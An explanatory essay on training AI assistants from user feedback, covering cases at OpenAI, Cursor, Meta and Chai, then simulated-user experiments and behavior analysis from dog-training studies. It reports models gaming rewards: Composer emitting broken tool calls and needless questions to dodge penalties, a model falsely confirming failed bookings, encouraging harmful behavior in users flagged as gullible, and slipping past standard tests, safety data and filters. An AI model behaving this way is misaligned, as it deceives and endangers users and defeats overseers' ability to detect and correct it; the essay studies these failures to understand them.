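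OpenAI also uses feedback to select test conversations, without rewarding the model for users' approval. For GPT-5.5, it collected conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors, then separately checked whether the new model's claims in the same situations were correct. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

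The commercial reasons for preferring a popular version remain. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

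### Cursor's five-hour loop

Programmers can often check an answer by running the code. Cursor relies on this when it trains Composer, its coding agent, on real users' reactions.

Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. This pace lets it train each version mostly on reactions to that same version. Older data would reflect how an earlier model behaved, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on it would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

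The engineers prefer real users to simulated ones because simulating a user introduces errors. They say simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Waiting time fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains, although the first two measures probably overlap with what Cursor rewards. Some of the drop in complaints could also come from shorter waits.

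Composer also found two ways to avoid low rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began producing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures were left out of the training data.

Training didn't have to reward the broken calls to make them more common. It was enough to penalize ordinary attempts. Suppose attempts at a hard task average −1 point and a discarded example counts as zero. If broken calls start at 1% of responses and the optimization pressure $\beta$ is 2, the reweighting formula gives

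$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-2}} \approx 0.069$$

so broken calls rise to about 7%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples.

The second problem was harder to recognize because asking clarifying questions is often good. Composer learned to ask them when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. For example, if an edit earns 1 point when the user keeps it and loses 1 point when the user rejects it, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns an average of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points. A question earns zero, so it scores higher than the edit even if the user's request was clear.

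Cursor's reward never penalized asking too many questions, so nothing limited the behavior. The share of replies containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but they argue that cheating is harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to finish their work and will object if it doesn't get done. Jackson and colleagues conclude that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

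Both exploits occurred because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. A broken tool call might well have annoyed the programmer, but Cursor had discarded the example. In the other case, staff found the problem by watching the edit rate, and they still had to change the reward themselves. Evidence of cheating from real users helps only if the company records it and scores it correctly.

The argument also applies better to some faults than others. A programmer will quickly notice code that doesn't run, but a security hole may not cause trouble for months, and Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The GPT-4o update shows that real people can approve of the behavior a company wants to prevent when they can't easily check the answers.

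Cursor didn't say how long either exploit lasted or how many users it affected. A five-hour cycle allows a quick repair, but four or five versions with the same fault could go out in a day before anyone notices it.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's experiment shows the trade-off more clearly because the three versions of its assistant differed only in the weight given to hearts during training. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety the same.

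| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The moderate version had only about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, but more than 60% of its increase in "bye". The researchers saw obvious gaming only in the aggressive version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. In the moderate version, the change showed up in counts of the word but wasn't yet obvious from reading individual conversations.

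Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with follow-up questions about half as often as the baseline, which fits people's habit of giving a heart as they leave a conversation. With ChatGPT's April update, by contrast, staff had worried that the model did too much to keep people talking. Two kinds of positive feedback can therefore push a model in opposite directions, depending partly on when people tend to give them.

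The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Reply length barely changed, so longer replies didn't cause the increase. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset those low scores. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both versions.

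Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would keep using Meta AI. Users whose share of replies given a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who already enjoy the product may both give more hearts and stay longer, so training a model to collect hearts won't necessarily make anyone else stay. The published results of the live test include hearts but don't include retention.

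The researchers found the goodbyes by comparing replies from the three versions. They had a sentiment classifier to measure tone, but they warned that reading conversations by hand doesn't scale and misses subtler changes. They describe a controlled test in their paper and don't say whether Meta released either trained version to everyone.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Companies tried to increase engagement by training chatbots on user reactions before ChatGPT's flattery became a public issue. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai did this on an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters.

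The researchers labeled a reply as engaging if the user kept the conversation going. A small reward model learned to predict this from millions of past replies. The app used those predictions to choose the best of four possible replies each time, without changing the chatbot's weights.

With 12 million training examples, the method made the average conversation about 51% longer than it was without the reward model. The paper's abstract lists gains of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its results is about 54%, and that partly reflects a switch to a better underlying chatbot.

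However, making conversations longer was not the best way to keep users. In a month-long test, the researchers compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for another, and the third predicted both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
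|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies to keep people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Choosing replies that people wouldn't want replaced barely lengthened conversations but retained about twice as many additional users. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Even a company that cares only about keeping customers has reason to be careful about rewarding long sessions.

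Figures for Zo, an earlier social chatbot from Microsoft, fit this pattern. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that people who had the longest sessions with Zo tended to have fewer sessions. This is only a correlation and may arise because different kinds of people prefer different ways of chatting.

Chai's star ratings were also hard to use as a reward, because 84.3% of rated messages received the maximum of four stars. Rewarding replies predicted to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, less than the margin of error, while rewarding those predicted to get at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. When most ratings are this high, a company may learn more from the few low ones than from small differences among the high ones.

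Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies, ratings and retention. They didn't measure whether people slept less, became dependent on the chatbot or saw less of their friends. The results are evidence that selecting replies can change how people use a product, but they don't show whether those people were better off.

### Comparing the four products

| Product | What it rewarded | Unwanted behavior | Who noticed | How soon |
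|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Thumbs ratings, among other signals | Flattery and validation | Some testers, then the public | Doubts before launch; OpenAI acted two days after full release |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | Broken tool calls and needless questions | Cursor's staff | Not stated |
| Meta AI test versions | Hearts, with helpfulness and safety | Early goodbyes and fewer follow-up questions | Researchers comparing versions | During the experiment |
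| Chai | Continued conversations, accepted replies and high ratings | None reported, but the study didn't measure harm | – | – |

In the three products with known problems, people found the fault by reading replies or tracking another measure, such as the share of responses that contained an edit, rather than from the reactions being rewarded. Meta could isolate the cause more easily than OpenAI because it kept a baseline version for comparison and changed only one weight, while OpenAI changed several things at once.

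Some faults are also easier to see than others. Software can count broken tool calls, and anyone can search for the word "bye". Praise for a business plan may be deserved, so someone has to read the plan to know whether the praise is a fault. OpenAI withdrew the April update quickly because its flattery had become absurd. The March version was flattering too, but OpenAI made it the default again as part of the repair.

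## What experiments with simulated users show

A company can't ethically let a live assistant learn to give dangerous advice to find out whether users would reward it. Researchers can test this with simulated users, which are language models that play people and rate the assistant's replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used them to study *feedback gaming*, which means getting good ratings by influencing or misleading the rater instead of serving them better.

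### Training on single ratings

Training on human preferences usually requires side-by-side comparisons, but a thumbs rating applies to only one reply. If one user gives a thumbs-up to an answer about prices and another gives a thumbs-down to an answer about insurance, nobody has compared the two answers. Meta handled this with its reward model for heart reactions. Williams and colleagues instead used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns directly from single replies marked good or bad.

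Training ran in rounds. The assistant talked with simulated users whose situations were new to it, and a rating model scored each reply from 1 to 10 as it thought the user would. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each score $k$ by the probability $p_k$ that the rating model gave it:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$$

If the rating model assigned a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reply scored 7.4. This average reflects differences too small to change a whole-number rating.

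The best sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations would supply ten of each. The assistant trained on those examples, talked with new users, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion weights. Another copy played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting where its ratings weren't realistic enough and GPT-4o-mini replaced it. No person rated any of the replies used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and GPT-4o-mini also judged most of the harmful behavior.

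### Four ways to earn a good rating

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggling with gambling, drinking, anger or a similar problem | Approval of the harmful behavior | Encouraging it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Reporting false success, or avoiding the subject |
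| Advice | Unsure about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Playing down the dangers |
| Politics | Asks for the assistant's opinion | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agreeing even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior increased in all four settings within a few rounds and then became more extreme. When a simulated transplant recipient asked whether it was safe to miss a dose of an anti-rejection drug, the trained assistant said one dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The assistant also cheerfully confirmed another user's anniversary dinner, although the restaurant's reservation system was down.

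The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. KTO can only learn from replies the model writes, so the training must have started from small differences between mostly acceptable replies, which added up over successive rounds.

### Targeting a small minority

In these first experiments, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward the harmful behavior. That is plausible for bookings, since no user could see that the tool had failed, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore created two kinds of therapy user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the assistant approved of their harmful behavior, and the others gave high ratings when it discouraged such behavior. Memory notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

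Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating the others appropriately. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant worker who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. Both sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The assistant told the independent Mateo to look for the causes of his stress, but it told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

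Targeting gameable users earns more reward than giving harmful replies to everyone. Suppose a harmful reply gains 1 point with a gameable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, giving the reply to everyone earns an average of $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ points, while giving it only to gameable users earns 1 point each time. The average reward is positive whenever the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable, and a note about the user's gullibility can raise that probability from 2% to nearly 100%.

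An assistant can apparently learn which users will reward an unwanted behavior and direct it only at them, provided that the conversation or the assistant's memory contains a cue to who they are. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been about 10 million people.

The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and in one experiment the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The assistant learned the harmful behavior faster with the color cue than with the gullibility cue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first.

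In another follow-up, the two groups' opening situations were identical, so the assistant could identify gameable users only from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. If these rates held when only 2% of users were gameable, then out of 1,000 users it would harm 15 gameable ones and 196 others. Low ratings from the 196 would probably train the behavior away. The 2% result therefore depends on a clear cue, which the researchers had put in the memory notes. Real memory notes are unlikely to be so blunt, though a long message history could be just as revealing.

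### Why standard tests showed little change

The researchers gave the trained models three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. One measures how much a user's hint changes the accuracy of answers to quiz questions. Another measures how much feedback on a poem, argument or math solution changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

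| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

An auditor might have noticed the higher scores of the politics model and of the therapy model trained only on gameable users. But the booking model, which had learned to deceive customers, scored exactly the same as before training. The advice model scored better than before, and so did the therapy model that targeted 2% of users.

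The tests, which included quiz questions and requests for comments on poems, contained none of the situations in which the models had learned to misbehave, such as a failed booking or a note describing the user as gullible. The therapy model still advised against drugs when a user without such a note asked about them, but adding two lines about the user's dependence on the chatbot reversed the advice.

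The learned behavior did, however, carry over to new problems within a setting and sometimes to other settings. The model trained on risky advice, for instance, also lied consistently about bookings. An auditor could therefore miss the behavior with a general test but find it with conversations like those the company trained on, which outsiders rarely have access to.

Reading a random sample of conversations can also miss the problem. If an assistant gives harmful advice to 80% of a 2% minority of users, it does so in 1.6% of conversations. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 20% chance of seeing no harmful advice ($0.984^{100} \approx 0.20$).

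Asking the model to explain itself didn't help much either. The researchers had a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this user, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. The results do suggest that a model's reassuring explanation is a poor way to check whether its advice is safe.

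### Two safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behavior by mixing examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

The therapy model trained with safety data scored better than the original model on tests, with 0.06 for sycophancy in answers, 0.24 for sycophancy in feedback and 0.04 for toxicity. A company that relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard worked. It probably failed because the safety examples covered general requests, while the simulated users kept rewarding harmful replies in the therapy conversations.

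The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations selected for training in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving the filter a short instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

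In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely reporting success. It then learned to discourage people from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to recognize. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. Users still gave low ratings when they heard about an error, so the assistant still had an incentive to avoid mentioning it.

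The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. For bookings and risky advice, it missed many of the harmful conversations, even though its instructions for bookings described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. For therapy and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant became harmful anyway. The assistant seems to have learned from borderline replies that more approving replies earned higher ratings, and then gone further than any example that passed the filter. Removing the worst examples therefore isn't enough if the remaining ratings still favor the worse of two acceptable replies.

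### How much the simulations can establish

The simulated raters were following instructions. In the booking setting, their prompt included the line "The user doesn't like errors." In therapy conversations about overspending, the prompt stated that the gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiments are good evidence that training can find and exaggerate whatever raters reward, but they don't measure how many real people would reward it.

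Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. They argue that some people will reward harmful replies because they want validation, because they rate before they see the consequences, or because they can't see what the assistant did. A few may reward them on purpose. Anthropic's study of rated Claude conversations supports part of this, since ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. But real users' preferences are probably much less consistent than those of a simulated user whose instructions never change.

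The simulated ratings were also the only reward, except in the runs with added safety data. Companies normally combine user ratings with other signals, and Meta's assistant, trained that way, learned to say goodbye too early rather than to encourage drug use. The severity of the harm in the simulations is therefore a poor guide to what a product would do, although other signals don't always provide enough protection, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

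Some of the situations were unrealistic too. The booking tool always failed, and people who took a risk always enjoyed it. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings. Measuring how often it occurs would require studying real use.

Harmful behavior also increased when the researchers repeated the basic experiment with three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion weights, so the problem isn't limited to the 8-billion-weight model. They expect stronger training methods to make feedback gaming more effective, because the fault lies in the feedback. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, however, training was unstable and the harm didn't increase much beyond what they had seen with one or two.

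They say they didn't use real users because repeatedly releasing such models would be expensive and raise ethical problems. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimize for user reactions, including Chai's. They think Chai's training could have contributed, but a few cases can't establish that it did.

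### An earlier study with human evaluators

Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) for evidence from real people. The study tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, using models with about 7 billion weights, which were small even for 2024.

The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

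Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in answers that evaluators approved | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
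| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed all those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

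The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people much less often. This makes the flawed reward a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

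This is good evidence that a model can learn from an imperfect stand-in for human judgment and then mislead actual people. It supports the booking result, because in both cases the raters couldn't fully check the work. It provides little evidence about whether people would reward encouragement to gamble or take drugs.

Williams and colleagues consider these results a conservative guide to what user feedback could do, because a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. The dog groomer may have told the assistant about the loan, the excitement and the fear of failing. But users also have more than three minutes and more at stake, and both help them notice mistakes. The study doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

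### Training for an audience's approval

People also use AI to write for others, and the audience's reaction can become a reward too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, who each commented on the messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of them chose, while in the other it also learned to predict their comments. The table gives the rates of unwanted behavior, as judged by GPT-4o, before and after training with comments.

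| Behavior | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were told to remain truthful. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

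The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the people in it only by characteristics such as age, education and income, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Some of the increases may not come from the audience's preferences. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.08% of contests against the original model's, practically a tie, but misleading claims still rose from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024 pitches. The study compares trained models with untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of extra training on sales pitches. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would be a useful comparison.

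The simulated customers predicted real people's preferences in the one case the researchers checked. When asked which sales pitch made them more likely to buy, people chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The result doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. El and Zou note that real customers can use outside knowledge to catch false claims, which might make such claims less rewarding in practice.

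In these experiments on newer models, training for simulated approval again increased deceptive or otherwise unwanted behavior in some cases, though not all. Kongsilp's 2026 customer-service experiment also resembles the booking result, since most of the conversations its simulated customers appeared to approve of had failed. But neither study retested the Llama-3-8B findings on whether a model would single out a vulnerable minority, or those on safety data and filtering.

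Today's leading assistants are far more capable than these models, so they may be better at recognizing which users will reward flattery. But they have also had more safety training, so it's hard to predict from the small models whether targeting would be more or less of a problem.

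## Testing which reward maintains a behavior

When a company finds that its assistant flatters people, there are several possible causes. Thumbs ratings or a score for friendly tone may reward flattery, and the model may also have learned it from the examples it imitated before it received any rewards. If the company removes the wrong cause, the flattery will continue. Behavior analysts have the same problem with a dog that jumps up on people. They define the behavior, count how often it happens, and then run an experiment to find out what maintains it.

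### Defining and counting the behavior

People who agree that a dog jumps up too much may still disagree about whether resting one paw on someone's knee counts as a jump. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Arnott and Hurtado-Parrado (2019), in *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, counted a jump only when the dog lifted both forelegs off the ground and touched its owner above the ankle. Two observers separately scored videos of 25 sessions and disagreed about only one.

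Sycophancy needs more than one definition because the word covers several behaviors. These three would work for the dog groomer's assistant:

| Behavior | Count a reply if | Don't count it if |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | It endorses a claim that the facts in the conversation contradict | The claim is true or a matter of taste |
| Undue praise | It rates the user's work higher than the assistant rates the same work from a stranger | It praises a part that deserves praise |
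| Caving | It drops a correct answer after an objection with no new fact or argument | The user gave a good reason to reconsider |

An assistant can show one form of sycophancy without the others. For example, "What a brilliant plan, but you lose 15 dollars a visit" contains undue praise but no false agreement. The forms can also have different causes. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested moved toward a user's suggested answer but mostly kept their own answer when the user objected, and a single sycophancy score would have hidden that difference.

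Two people should then label the same replies without seeing each other's labels. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when the behavior is rare. If each rater labels a random 10% of replies as flattering, they will still agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82\%$ of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raters' actual agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If they agree on 94% of replies in this example, kappa is $0.12/0.18 \approx 0.67$. A company that uses an AI grader should also use kappa to compare the grader's labels with people's labels.

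The next step is to measure a baseline, which is a count of the behavior before anyone changes anything. For an assistant, this means running a fixed set of prompts on a recorded model version with memory turned off. If 80 of 400 replies show false agreement, the baseline is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a later result of 18% could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had no such count for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update. The prompts should resemble the product's real conversations, since general tests missed the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

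### Changing only the user's opinion

A baseline can't show why an assistant agrees with a false claim. The assistant might be bad at arithmetic rather than too ready to defer to the user. A paired test can distinguish between these explanations, and anyone can run a small one in two new chats.

The tester sends the groomer's plan twice with the same figures, asking each time whether the business makes money on each visit. The only difference is that the user adds "I think it does" to one version and "I think it doesn't" to the other. The correct answer is no both times. Poor arithmetic should produce about as many wrong answers in either version, so any consistent difference comes from the stated opinion.

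One plan is too few to measure the effect. Imagine a test with 200 loss-making plans. For 40 of them, the assistant wrongly calls the business profitable only when the user thinks so. For 8, it makes that mistake only when the user thinks the opposite. The other 152 plans get the same verdict in both versions. The effect of the opinion is therefore

$$\frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{40 - 8}{200} = 16 \text{ percentage points}$$

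with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{48 - 5.1}}{200} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

so luck is a poor explanation. A third version with no opinion would show whether the user's optimism makes the assistant worse or the user's doubt makes it better. The test should include profitable plans too, because an assistant that contradicts everyone is no improvement.

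A user's opinion can also be legitimate evidence, for example if the user is an accountant who has seen the books. The prompt should therefore contain every fact needed for the answer, so that the opinion adds no information.

To test for undue praise, the tester presents the same plan twice, with the user claiming once to have written it and once to be reviewing a stranger's work. To test for caving, the tester varies the user's objection. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first, so that ignorance couldn't count as caving. They also averaged over 11 objections because some wordings changed far more answers than others. A tester who used only one mild objection might wrongly conclude that a model was firm.

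These tests identify what prompts the behavior. Finding out what rewarded it takes an experiment on consequences.

### Functional analysis

Watching what usually follows a behavior can suggest which reward maintains it but can't confirm it, because something can follow a behavior every time without making it more frequent. Hall, Protopopova and Wynne (2015), in *The role of environmental and owner-provided consequences in canine stereotypy*, describe an earlier study of 400 online videos of dogs chasing their tails. Owners encouraged the dog in 43% of the videos. Their attention may be the cause, but a dog that enjoys the chase might spin just as often when alone.

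A *functional analysis* varies the consequences of the behavior instead. Brian Iwata and colleagues first reported the method in 1982, for people with developmental disabilities who injured themselves. In each test condition, the experimenter gives one suspected reward every time the behavior occurs, and only then. In the control condition, the experimenter gives the suspected rewards regardless of what the person or animal does. If the behavior is more frequent in a test condition than in the control, the reward in that condition reinforces it.

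The control condition includes the rewards because attention can excite a dog and make it jump more, even if jumping has never earned attention. A control without attention couldn't separate this excitement from reinforcement. When the dog gets attention in both conditions, the main difference is whether the attention depends on jumping.

### Five dogs that jumped up

Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues asked owners to run these conditions at home, in three-minute sessions that began when the owner came through the door. In the attention condition, the owner ignored the dog until it jumped, then petted or talked to it for 10 seconds. In the object condition, the owner held an item the dog wanted and let the dog have it for 10 seconds after each jump. A third condition tested whether jumping got the dog out of obeying commands, and in a fourth the owner ignored the dog throughout. The control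 condition was free play with regular attention. Each dog went through all five conditions at least four times, in random order.

Objects maintained the jumping in four dogs, and the owner's attention maintained it in one. The result was clear for one dog, which averaged 6.5 jumps per session when jumping earned an object and no more than 1.5 in any other condition. Another averaged 9.6 jumps for objects and 8 for attention, which were too close to separate directly. The researchers chose objects after comparing both conditions with all the others, but attention may well have mattered too. A third dog needed 50 sessions because the first 30 were inconclusive.

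The test may also have taught the dogs some of the jumping it measured. Owners had picked objects that their dogs already jumped for, and the dogs then got one after every jump. The researchers acknowledge that object conditions have produced false positives in people.

As a treatment, four of the owners then gave the dog its object or attention on a timer, 10 seconds on and 10 seconds off, whether or not it jumped. Jumping fell by an average of 25 to 64% in three dogs and barely changed in the fourth. In a single follow-up session about five weeks after the owners' training ended, two dogs didn't jump at all, one jumped 71% less than before, and the fourth had hardly improved.

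That is encouraging but weak support for the diagnosis. The drop in one of the three successful cases was small enough to be due to chance. The "before" figures came from test sessions in which every jump earned a reward, so the dogs may have jumped less often in ordinary life even before treatment. No dog received a treatment based on the wrong reward, which would have shown whether the diagnosis mattered.

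### Five dogs with repetitive habits

Hall and colleagues studied dogs that chased lights, licked the floor or circled for long periods. They divided each session into 10-second intervals and recorded whether the behavior occurred in each one. They then treated three of the dogs.

| Dog | Behavior | What maintained it | Intervals with the behavior, before and at the end of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
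| Maisey | Chasing lights | Movement of the light | 47% → 2% |
| Norman | Chasing lights | Movement of the light | Not treated |
| Shellie | Circling | Owner's attention | 33% → 5% |
| Tina | Licking the floor | Owner's attention | 92% → 0% |
| Jimmie | Circling | Unclear | Not treated |

Shellie, a dog, circled when someone approached the front door. To stop the circling, the owner would say "sit" and then praise Shellie for sitting. In the test, Shellie circled most when circling led to this response. Being taken outside, the other obvious reward, made no difference.

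That pattern appeared only when the owner ran the sessions; 16 earlier sessions in which an experimenter gave the attention had been inconclusive. Tina's licking also declined with the experimenter and returned with the owner. The effect of a consequence can therefore depend on who provides it, which is a reason not to assume that paid raters reward the same things as an assistant's users.

Maisey's results were misleading at first. She chased the light most when chasing made it move, but she also chased it fairly often when it went out each time she pounced. The researchers suspected that she couldn't tell the two conditions apart, since both began with a still light on the ground. They ran several lights-out sessions in a row, and her chasing fell to the level of the control condition. It rose again as soon as the light moved, so the drop wasn't just due to tiredness.

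The treatments did more than withhold the reward. Maisey also earned food for waving a paw, and the owners of Shellie and Tina put them alone in another room for 10 seconds when they misbehaved. The improvements therefore can't all count as evidence for the diagnosis. Extra sessions with Tina provide clearer evidence. She licked in 0% of intervals when her owner was away, 70% when licking brought attention, and 0% when she got attention whether or not she licked.

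### OpenAI's search for the goblins

Functional analysis works on a dog because the dog keeps learning during the sessions. A deployed model doesn't, so a user can't discover what maintains its flattery by answering warmly in one chat and coldly in the next. The relevant consequences are the scores the model received in training, which usually only the company can inspect or change.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of a company tracing a habit to a reward. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI came to suspect a reward it had designed for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality, rather than user ratings. But the same steps would apply to a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

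The behavior was easy to count. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for "goblin". Deciding which words to count still took some judgment. In a later search of training data, OpenAI classified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same tic but found that most uses of "frog" were relevant.

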